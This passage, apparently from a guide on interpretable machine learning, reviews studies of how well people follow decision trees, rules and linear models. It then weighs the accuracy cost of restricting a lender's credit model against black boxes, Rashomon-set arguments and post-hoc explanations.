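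Slack and colleagues also wanted a measure of size that works for every type of model. They counted the operations a computer performs to classify one case. In a tree, each test takes three: looking up a value, checking whether this point is a leaf, and making the comparison. The leaf at the end adds two more. A case that reaches a leaf at depth $d$ therefore needs

$$3d + 2$$

operations, which is 17 at depth five and 32 at depth ten. The applicant in the loan example, who meets two tests, needs eight.

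People took longer as the count rose for all three types of model, and some spent more than half an hour on a network. They also made more mistakes on trees with higher counts. Accuracy showed no clear trend for the regressions or the networks, perhaps because the counts for those models varied less, or because some participants never understood the worksheets.

Participants consistently failed on the largest networks, and Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models of more than 100 operations. The evidence for this limit is weak because only neural networks were that large, so the failures may have come from the type of model instead of its size, as the researchers acknowledge. They did not test a tree with a path of 33 tests, the length needed to pass 100 operations. The operations also differ in difficulty: most people can see at once that 26,000 is less than 30,000,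 but they would want a calculator to multiply −85 by −2.42.

### Depth for one case, leaves for the whole tree

In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied only trees and systematically varied their shape. Their survey had 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves that sort animals into classes such as mammals and insects. The 69 respondents were computer science students and researchers, many of them experts in data mining, and 52 finished the whole survey.

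| Task | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say which features would have to change for a different class | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property of a class, such as a bird that cannot fly | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The depth of the deepest leaf needed to answer the question mattered most, though people usually overlook it. When Piltaver and colleagues moved the answer further down the tree and kept the rest of the tree's shape fixed, classification took significantly longer in 13 of 18 comparisons. Adding leaves had a weaker effect, mostly on the harder questions. Neither change had a statistically significant effect on accuracy, although accuracy in the easiest task was already too high to vary much.

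Respondents also rated 11 trees as wholes. The average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.57 for the tree's depth. The depth of a leaf therefore matters more to the applicant, while the number of leaves matters more to the auditor. But 11 small trees are weak evidence for any particular limit, and the largest had about a third of the leaves that the lender means to allow.

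How a tree looks can matter as much as its size. On a scale from −3 to 3, respondents preferred a tree with four leaves to one with ten by an average of 1.92. They preferred a coloured diagram to the same tree in plain text by 2.31, though they may have grown used to that style of diagram because the survey used it throughout. They preferred meaningful names for features and classes to meaningless ones by 1.54, which supports Freitas's complaint that counting parts ignores what the parts mean. Respondents had more trouble with statements containing "not" than with extra depth or extra leaves.

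Many respondents had a clear preference between a deeper tree with yes-no tests and a shallower tree with three-answer tests, and about half of them favoured each. Shallow trees whose tests have several answers, like those of Park and colleagues, may therefore suit some readers and annoy others.

Experience made little difference when respondents checked statements, but it made a large difference on harder tasks. Experts found the unusual property 89% of the time, compared with 64% for students. Testing the model on the lender's data scientists is therefore a poor way to learn whether applicants can follow it, since applicants may know less about decision trees than any of these respondents.

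A tree may not even be the best way to present a tree. Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011), in *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, compared formats in a credit-scoring setting. Their participants, business students who had not used any of the formats before, were more accurate, faster and more confident with decision tables than with trees or rules, and also said they liked tables best. The loan tree makes a short table:

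| Late payments | Income | Debt ratio | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two or more | Below 30,000 dollars | Any | Default |
| Two or more | 30,000 dollars or more | Any | Repay |
| Fewer than two | Any | Above 40% | Default |
| Fewer than two | Any | 40% or less | Repay |

The table represents the same model, so the lender could offer both and let people choose. However, a 1992 study found that people preferred trees in games, and a table becomes unwieldy when many features interact.

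### More time or more mistakes

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) tested rule sets in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*. To rule out prior knowledge, they handwrote rules about which meals and medicines suit various aliens. Participants had to use the rules to make a recommendation, check someone else's, or say whether a change in the alien's circumstances would affect whether a recommendation suited it.

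Each extra line in the rule set added about one second to the time people took to answer correctly, and each newly defined concept added about six. Repeating the same condition in several lines made no significant difference. Surprisingly, people were 8 to 13 seconds faster when a concept was written out inside the rules than when it had its own name and definition. This result suggests that if a lender defines "poor payment record" once and uses the phrase throughout, going back to the definition can take readers more time than the shorter wording saves.

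None of these kinds of complexity had a significant effect on accuracy. This seems to contradict Slack and colleagues' results for trees, but the two groups of participants were very different. Lage and colleagues analysed only 367 of the 900 people they recruited, mainly because the rest had not got a full set of three practice questions right. They also told participants to prioritise accuracy over speed. People who have shown that they can do a task, and who can take as long as they like, will mostly slow down when the task gets harder.

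The exclusions were sensible, since many recruits were rushing through to collect their payment. But a lender cannot exclude applicants who fail a practice question, so it should expect a longer tree to make some of them slower and more likely to answer wrongly. It should also separately test counterfactual questions, such as "what would have got me the loan?", because in Lage and colleagues' experiments these took roughly 9 to 21 seconds longer than simulation and produced more errors.

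### Asking people whether they understand

Asking people whether a model makes sense to them is much quicker than testing whether they can follow it. *Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) compared such ratings with a measure of actual understanding. In the study, 49 people read written explanations of decision trees that predict heart disease. Some explanations gave only the patient's own path through the tree, and others listed every rule for high risk. Participants rated how well they understood the model, then marked the features it used.

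| Explanation | Leaves in the tree | Rating of understanding (0 to 1) | Features marked wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path, easier | 6 | 0.71 | 7% |
| One path, harder | 9 | 0.67 | 13% |
| All high-risk rules, easier | 6 | 0.72 | 19% |
| All high-risk rules, harder | 10 | 0.74 | 30% |

Errors more than quadrupled from the top row to the bottom, while the ratings barely changed. Part of the difference between the two kinds of explanation may come from the scoring, because people reading the full rules had to mark every feature in the tree, including those that did not affect the patient. The comparison between easier and harder versions is fairer, although the harder ones also contained surprising rules. Many participants misread "even if", as in "high risk even if not a heavy smoker", and left out the feature that followed it, a mistake the ratings would not have revealed.

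### When a visible model hides its mistakes

A loan officer benefits from being able to work out a model's prediction only if it helps her make decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether this ability helps people make decisions. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model.

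In the first experiment, some participants saw a model with two features and others a model with eight. Half of each group saw the weights. The two-feature model added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom and 1,000 dollars for each square foot. Everyone saw the same details of the same apartments, and the two models' rounded predictions matched on nearly all of them, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for a new apartment, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

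The last two apartments were meant to catch people who trusted the model when it was wrong. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000 to the model's prediction. A sensible person would have guessed a much lower price.

A second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the national average. Converting the published test results into standard deviations, which express a gap relative to how much people's answers vary, gives these approximate effects:

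| Comparison | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of the visible two-feature model in guessing the model's prediction | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Difference in how closely people followed the visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model | 0.06 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) |
| How much closer people stayed to the bad prediction when the weights were visible | 0.2 | 0.3 |

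A small, visible model was much easier for people to simulate, as its supporters promise. But people followed it no more closely on ordinary apartments, even though they would have done better by accepting its predictions. When the model was badly wrong, seeing its weights made people slightly less likely to correct it.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers distracted people from the strange apartment. Another possibility was anchoring, since people who could simulate the model well had just written down its inflated price, which may have raised their own estimates.

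In the third experiment, participants gave their own estimates for all the apartments before seeing any model. Showing them the model's weights then did no measurable harm. The fourth experiment left out the simulation question to remove that source of anchoring, and half the participants saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the weights again stayed closer to the bad predictions than people who didn't, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. With the message, the gap disappeared for one unusual apartment and fell to about 0.16 for the other, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

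This fits the idea that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment, but does not prove it, because the message also included a request to take the odd layout into account, which was nearly an instruction to change the estimate. For a lender, preventing such mistakes matters more than explaining them. Software can flag applications unlike those in the training data, and officers can write down their own judgment before they see the tree's prediction.

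The eight-feature model with visible weights was harder to simulate than the other three, including the hidden models, so showing people a model without keeping it small can make it harder to follow. The results still do not favor black boxes, because visible weights can help people find flaws. The researchers designed their traps by reading the weights and noticing how heavily the model weighted bathrooms. An auditor could find the same flaw before anyone used the model, whereas officers working through case after case might never see it. People did not necessarily question the information on the screen, just as data scientists accepted the error that Kaur and colleagues had planted.

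The participants were members of the public guessing prices for a small fixed payment. Loan officers with years of experience and something to lose could behave differently, in either direction. The model was also a weighted sum, whereas a decision tree shows a loan officer only a few comparisons for each case, which may distract her less. Participants who saw the two-feature model could also see six features it ignored, and may have thought it crude.

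### Predicting a model without following it

Another weakness of simulation tests is that people can sometimes predict the behavior of a model they could not follow. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) showed 1,250 people political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how it worked. Participants then predicted which of two new posts the algorithm would rank higher.

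People did best when the algorithm met three conditions: its ranking depended on something that readily comes to mind, that something formed a single idea, and people agreed with the algorithm about how the idea applied. When the algorithm failed any of these, they did little better than guessing. Some of the predictable algorithms used large language models, while some of the unpredictable ones only counted certain words, which people failed to notice.

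Those language models would be highly interpretable under Molnar's earlier definition, which is based on prediction, but they are not under the restricted-complexity definition, because nobody worked through their calculations. A refused applicant might likewise predict a random forest's decision without being able to check it. A simulation test therefore needs the comparison group that sees only examples, so that the tree's contribution can be measured as the accuracy it adds beyond that group's.

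Studies can also ask people to state the rule, since people may predict a model's output correctly without understanding it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), participants learned to predict how an invented AI system classified graphs, with highlights showing the region that mattered. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have predicted well without fully grasping the rule, for instance by learning that certain highlighted shapes went with certain answers. This is less likely with a decision tree, because its rules are written out, but a person can still trace a path correctly without being able to say afterwards why it ended in a refusal.

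### Choosing a tree by how well people read it

A lender with enough measurements of people's performance could use them to choose a model. Cohen Arbiv, Lovat and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, used decision trees to teach people to recognise when a patient might have cancer and needed more tests. Adding rules gave people more knowledge but also more to take in. Comprehension varied with the characteristics of the tree, so the researchers trained a second model to predict comprehension and used it to select trees. In further experiments with data on Crohn's disease, people understood the material and classified cases significantly better.

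This would mean replacing the number of leaves in the penalty from the first section's training objective with a prediction of how many readers will make mistakes. A 2018 method by Lage and others, which Slack and colleagues describe, goes further by running user studies during the search for a model. The number of nodes best reflected people's performance on some data sets, and the average path length did on others, so a formula from someone else's experiment may not suit a lender's own data.

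The lender should be especially careful about applying such a formula to larger trees. A relationship measured on 6 to 11 leaves could easily break down at 32, for example if readers start to skim. It is safer to test a few trees across the whole range the lender is considering, on its own forms, with officers and recent applicants as the readers. Real applicants also have outside knowledge, which experiments exclude by using invented features and alien recipes. An applicant convinced that her income was the problem may misread a tree that doesn't use income.

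## What the restriction costs in accuracy and when to accept it

Tests with readers show how large a tree people can follow, but they don't measure how much accuracy the lender loses by stopping at that size. A larger model might catch defaults that a 32-leaf tree misses, or it might predict no better, so the lender has to train both and compare them.

### Measuring the cost

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends starting with simple models, adding complexity gradually and comparing performance along the way. Suppose the lender has by now collected 25,000 loans. It trains on 20,000 of them and holds back 5,000, of which 1,000 ended in default. It finds the best tree it can for each limit on leaves, then trains boosted trees with no limit on their size. The invented results are:

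| Model | Correct predictions (of 5,000) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 leaf (everyone repays) | 4,000 | 80.0% |
| 4 leaves | 4,250 | 85.0% |
| 16 leaves | 4,345 | 86.9% |
| 32 leaves | 4,360 | 87.2% |
| 64 leaves | 4,365 | 87.3% |
| 256 leaves | 4,330 | 86.6% |
| Boosted trees | 4,385 | 87.7% |

Increasing the tree from 4 leaves to 16 adds 95 correct predictions, and the next 16 leaves add only 15. The largest tree does worse because it has learned chance patterns. At the readers' limit of 32 leaves, the tree makes 25 fewer correct predictions than the boosted trees, a difference of half a percentage point.

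Even that gap might be due to chance. To check, the lender should compare the two models loan by loan and count only the loans that exactly one model gets right, since the rest do not affect the difference. Suppose the boosted trees alone are right on 125 loans and the small tree alone on 100. The difference is 25 loans, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{125 + 100} = 15$, so a 95% interval runs from roughly 4 loans in the small tree's favour to 54 in favour of the boosted trees.

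The cost of the restriction also depends on the kind of error. If the tree's 25 extra errors are ten missed defaults at 5,000 dollars each and 15 good borrowers refused at 500 dollars each, the restriction costs 57,500 dollars, or 11.50 dollars per application. The lender can weigh that against what it would spend on complaints and audits with a model nobody can read. A lender who sets interest rates by risk should also draw the curve for AUC, since a tree with 32 leaves can distinguish at most 32 levels of risk and may fall further behind on AUC than on accuracy.

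Comparing the accuracy of an interpretable model with that of a more complex one is only fair if both are built with the same data and similar effort. Rudin objects to comparing the 1984 algorithm CART with a deep network from 2018 and attributing the difference in accuracy to interpretability. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas describe a way to trace the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity automatically, by tuning a model for accuracy and three kinds of simplicity at once: few features, few interactions between them, and few effects that change direction.

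### Why a small model might lose nothing

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. Her claim is about structured data with meaningful features, such as the loan records, where she writes that complex classifiers often do no better than much simpler ones after good data preparation. Her best-known example is COMPAS, which a short rule list matched in accuracy.

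She also draws on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, whose data included free-text trouble tickets and cable records from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models' results helped the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions. The most accurate models in the end were sparse. This is good evidence for building a readable model early, but weaker evidence for stopping there, because a team could use the readable model to clean its data and then train a black box on the result.

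A more general argument starts from the Rashomon set, which consists of all the models in a class that do nearly as well as the best one:

$$R(\epsilon) = \{\, f \in F : L(f) \le L(f^*) + \epsilon \,\}.$$

Here $F$ is the class, $f^*$ is its best model, $L$ measures error and $\epsilon$ is the margin. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. According to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025), the margin typically corresponds to a loss of 1% to 3% in accuracy. In the lender's table, every tree with 16 or more leaves is within a two-point margin of the boosted trees.

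Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models*, argued that a large Rashomon set is likely to contain a simple model. Rudin retells the argument in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), and it goes roughly like this:

1. Treat each model as a point, with models that behave alike close together.
2. If the Rashomon set is large, it may contain a whole ball of models, meaning one good complex model and everything within some distance $\delta$ of it.
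3. Suppose that every complex model has a simple model within $\delta$.
4. Then the ball contains a simple model, and that model is good because everything in the ball is good.

Noise makes the set of models with nearly the best accuracy large. Suppose two models disagree about 50 of 1,000 applicants, and model A always picks the likelier outcome for those 50. If the likelier outcome happens 98% of the time, A gets 49 of them right on average and B gets one, so A leads by 4.8 percentage points. If it happens only 55% of the time, A averages 27.5 right and B 22.5, so A leads by only half a point. Loan defaults are probably closer to the second case, because they often follow a lost job or an illness that an application form could not have recorded.

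The argument depends most on the third step. Rudin says that classes of functions are often nested in a way that makes this step true, as when low-degree polynomials approximate high-degree ones. But it fails for sums of single-feature curves on the seasonal loans, however many good complex models exist. A simpler model may also still be too long to read, and a proof that a good one exists does not show how to find it.

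Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, studied the Rashomon ratio, the share of models in a class that belong to the Rashomon set. They showed that noisier data lead to larger ratios, partly because noise makes complex models overfit, so analysts move to a simpler class, where a larger share of models is nearly optimal. This helps to explain why simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones on noisy records. But a large ratio within a simple class does not by itself show that the class is accurate enough, because most small trees could be nearly as good as the best small tree while all of them are less accurate than a black box.

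The argument is therefore best used as a reason to search, and the lender's accuracy curve shows whether the search succeeded. Older work by the statistician David Hand, cited in *General Pitfalls*, also supports searching, since it found that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones. If predictive power means the improvement over predicting repayment for everyone, the lender's 32-leaf tree has 360/385, or 94%, of the boosted trees' power, while the four-leaf tree has only 65%.

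### Equally good models with different reasons

If many models are nearly as good as the best, the lender could have used many others in place of its tree, and they may give some applicants different answers. Two trees that each misclassify 640 of the 5,000 held-out loans could disagree on as many as 1,280, because when two yes-or-no predictions differ, exactly one is wrong. Real trees usually disagree far less because they tend to get the same hard cases wrong.

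These trees can also reach the same refusal by different paths, as a tree retrained on slightly different data can. Each path accurately describes how its own tree reached the decision, but doesn't show that the data support no other reason for refusing her, so she might fairly ask why the lender chose that tree. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) describes such models as capturing different aspects of the data and lists the reliability of explanations among the things this affects. The additive models that disagreed about racial bias in defendants' records are a serious example.

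Loan officers can choose among such trees only if the lender can list them. Until recently, listing them took a lot of memory and time, even for small trees. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an approximate method that is orders of magnitude faster and regularly finds almost all of the trees.

The lender could use such a list to count how many of the near-best trees would approve each applicant its chosen tree refuses. If most of them would, a loan officer should review the application. Equally accurate black boxes, such as two boosted models, can also refuse different people, but nobody can compare the models directly to see why.

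### Comparisons with ordinary black boxes

*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) is the study most often cited against the trade-off. It compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular data sets, tuning all of them in 68,500 runs, and concluded that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. This means that a readable model does not have to be less accurate, although it may be on a particular data set.

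It also concerns the form of the model more than its size. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, measured both. His complexity count is the number of fitted parts that a reviewer would have to inspect: leaves for boosted trees, table entries for explainable boosting machines, and terms for RuleFit, which extracts rules from many trees and keeps a weighted selection. IAIML-R, his own method, combines short patterns in a weighted sum. On 24 real data sets, the averages were:

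| Model | AUC | Parts to inspect |
|---|---|---|
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 0.909 | 3,051 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.908 | 2,278 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 0.908 | 1,674 |
| RuleFit | 0.900 | 133 |
| IAIML-R | 0.900 | 140 |

The additive model matched the boosted trees in accuracy but was about as large. Its parts are much easier to understand, because hundreds of table entries form a single curve that a person can see at once. Cutting the model to about 130 weighted terms lowered AUC by a little under one point. That is a small loss, but 130 terms is still far more than the lender's auditor planned to read.

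A restriction can even raise accuracy if it suits the data. In one of Krishnamoorthy's artificial tests, the outcome depended on two pairs of features among 100 features. A variant of his method that looks for such pairs scored 0.960, compared with 0.881 for XGBoost. On another test, which required combinations of three features, every model did little better than guessing.

*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* shows which restrictions reduce accuracy the most, and the answer depends on the task. The benchmark compares 16 interpretable methods with one another on 216 real data sets, so it doesn't measure how far they fall short of black boxes. On the 137 data sets where models had to predict a quantity, explainable boosting machines ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and a direct comparison found no significant difference between the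 two. Linear models ranked last, with decision trees not far above them. The benchmark limited trees to a depth of six, so a tree could predict at most 64 different values, which is a severe limitation when predicting something like a house price.

The methods were hard to rank by accuracy on the 79 data sets with yes-no outcomes. Explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, naive Bayes (a simple probability method) did badly, and the results of the rest overlapped. The researchers also tried and failed to predict the most accurate method from properties such as the number of features, the amount of noise and the balance of outcomes. A lender choosing between a tree, a point score and an additive model therefore has to try all three to find out which is most accurate on its data.

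In the benchmark, symbolic regression did very well on small data sets but less well relative to the other methods as the data sets grew, and extra training time did not help. Its formulas had stayed very short, so the researchers suspect that favoring simplicity kept it from using finer patterns that the larger data sets could have supported. The lender should redraw its accuracy curve when it has many more loans, because a 32-leaf limit can then sacrifice more accuracy.

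### Comparisons with foundation models for tables

Most of these studies used boosted trees as the standard to beat, but that standard has risen since 2025. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network that its developers train once, usually on huge numbers of artificial tables. To use it, the lender supplies all its past loans together with a new application, and the network predicts the outcome without further training. *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the top ten entries on TabArena, a public benchmark, were all tabular foundation models or highly optimised automatic systems.

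TabArena covers 51 data sets and gives each method an Elo score, as in chess. A default random forest has 1,000 points, and according to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of data sets. Improvability is the average percentage by which the best method on each data set reduces a model's error. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reproduce the full leaderboard of 99 entries as of October 2026. These are some of them, using single tuned versions of the linear model, the explainable boosting machine and CatBoost:

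| Model | Elo, all 51 | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression | Improvability, all 51 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 7.6% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,389 | 1,391 | 1,497 | 16.9% |
| Explainable boosting machine | 1,220 | 1,268 | 1,105 | 21.2% |
| Linear model | 949 | 1,027 | 397 | 34.6% |

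By these Elo scores, the explainable boosting machine would beat CatBoost on about 27% of data sets and Kumo-Tabular on about one in 70. Elo depends on how often a model wins or loses, not by how much. By improvability, CatBoost's error is very roughly 5% lower than the explainable boosting machine's, and Kumo-Tabular's is about 18% lower. If the explainable boosting machine had an AUC of 0.900 and error meant the distance from a perfect score of 1, CatBoost would reach about 0.905 and Kumo-Tabular about 0.918.

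The claim that restricted models nearly match black boxes was close to true when the comparison was with boosted trees, but it is less true now. The loss in accuracy is larger when predicting quantities than when predicting categories, as in the *Microscope* benchmark. The leaderboard doesn't include small trees, point scores or rule lists, which would probably lose more accuracy than the additive model does.

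The lender may lose less accuracy than the benchmark indicates, for two reasons. First, the benchmark uses fixed tables, so it can't measure the gain from reading a model and then improving the data, which is Rudin's main argument. Second, a foundation model can help build a readable one. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) used a foundation model to choose four interactions for an explainable boosting machine, which then ranked above XGBoost on average across a collection of regression data sets. The lender would need the foundation model only during training.

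A foundation model is also harder to follow than an ordinary black box. Its prediction for one applicant depends on all the past loans supplied with her application, so even someone who could do the arithmetic would need the other borrowers' records to check the prediction.

### Images, text and general-purpose AI

Rudin has good reason to limit her claim to structured data. She accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, but thinks researchers can build some forms of interpretability into vision models without losing accuracy. Prototype networks are evidence for this, though they restrict only the last step of the computation.

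The Rashomon argument is also weaker for images. People nearly always agree on what a clear photograph of a cardinal shows, so there is little of the noise that can make a simple model as accurate as a complex one. No short rule about pixels comes close to the accuracy of a good network. On a curve like the lender's, accuracy would still be rising long after the model had become too complex to follow.

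For general-purpose AI, nobody can measure how much accuracy a readable model would give up, because there is no readable model to compare. No set of a few hundred rules can write software or answer arbitrary questions. Even in weight-sparse transformers, only small circuits are readable.

The designer then has to decide which part of the system can be small. If applicants send scanned bank statements, a large model could extract the monthly income and a small tree could make the decision. A clerk can check the income against the statement, so it is safer to use than a concept score that only the network can calculate. The lender could also ask a general-purpose AI to propose features or write the program that trains the tree, and the model used on applicants would still have only 32 leaves.

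### A restricted model or an explained black box

The lender could instead keep the boosted trees and explain them afterwards. Rudin's main objection is that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be equal to it, so the lender could use the explanation instead, and any other explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and applicants can't tell whether theirs is wrong.

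A simple model can match the predictions of the model it imitates while relying on a factor that the original never used. Rudin points to ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, which fitted a linear model that included race. A model that uses only age and criminal history could produce similar predictions, because both are correlated with race in the data. The linear model might therefore predict well even if COMPAS never used race.

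The dilemma is strongest against explanations that imitate the whole model, such as a small tree trained on a forest's predictions. It doesn't rule out statements about a single case. The lender can change an applicant's debt ratio to 39%, run the boosted trees again and truthfully tell her that she would have been approved at that ratio. That statement is completely faithful to the model but can't replace it. It also doesn't let her check the decision herself or see how the lender treats anyone else.

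An imperfect explanation may still help. In *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026), explanations with 10% noise led to significantly better results than no explanation. But the user in that experiment was a language model, so the finding may not apply to people such as loan officers.

In *The Future of Human-Centric Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not Post-Hoc Explanations*, Swamy and colleagues (2025) object that applications tend to rely on a single explanation method, even though research has found that different methods systematically give conflicting explanations for the same cases and the same black box.

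A small example shows how this can happen without any error. Suppose a black box in effect predicts default for anyone with a high debt ratio, and for anyone with both late payments and a low income. An applicant has all three problems. Three methods score how much each one contributed to her refusal:

| Method | Debt ratio | Late payments | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix one problem and see whether the prediction changes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
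| Give one problem to an applicant who has none | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Add the problems in every possible order and average the changes (Shapley values) | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

By the first method, nothing mattered, because fixing any one problem leaves another route to refusal. By the second, only debt mattered. The third, which is the basis of the popular method SHAP, divides the blame. All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. A defender of post-hoc explanation can reasonably say that the lender should decide which question it wants answered. But the applicant sees only one row and can't tell from it that the others exist. If she had the rule itself, she could work out all three.

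Explainers give conflicting accounts of a single model that is already in use. Equally good trees also conflict, but they are different models, so the lender can settle the matter by adopting one.

Swamy and colleagues want neural networks that are interpretable by design, and reject both explaining black boxes and returning to traditional simple models. So far, such networks have mostly made only one step readable. For the loan records, a small tree comes within about half a point of the boosted trees, so there is little reason to wait for better networks.

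### Which to choose

A restricted model is the better choice when tests show it loses little accuracy and somebody has to check or dispute individual decisions. The case for it is stronger if staff know relevant facts missing from the data. A loan officer who can see that the decision tree doesn't use an applicant's new job knows she needs to allow for it. With a black box, she would have to guess whether the model had already accounted for it.

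The case for a simple model is even stronger when people type in the data by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, a model with 130 inputs gets at least one wrong value for 73% of applicants, while a model with three inputs does for 3%. These errors could easily erase a half-point lead that the larger model had on clean test data. Records can also have unknown flaws, like the hospital data in which asthma seemed protective, which is another reason to want a model that experts can read before anyone relies on it.

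A black box is easier to justify when it is much more accurate than any readable model, errors have serious consequences, and the results soon show whether the model was right. A company forecasting tomorrow's demand for electricity finds out every day how well it did, and no customer needs to contest the forecast. A black box can also be justified when lives are at stake. If a model that reads scans misses far fewer tumours than any readable alternative, most patients would want the hospital to use it, provided the hospital had tested it on patients like them and kept checking its results.

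Rudin wrote that she had not yet met a high-stakes application that required a complete black box, but her examples came mainly from tabular data and from before foundation models. The lender should still train a strong black box, because otherwise it cannot know how much accuracy it loses by limiting its tree. If the gap is several points, it can look for a missing feature or interaction, try an additive model, or raise the limit and test the larger tree on readers. If none of that closes the gap and the lender decides to use the black box, it should tell refused applicants only what it has confirmed by running the model on their own cases. It should never present the path through a tree trained to imitate the black box as the reason for a refusal.
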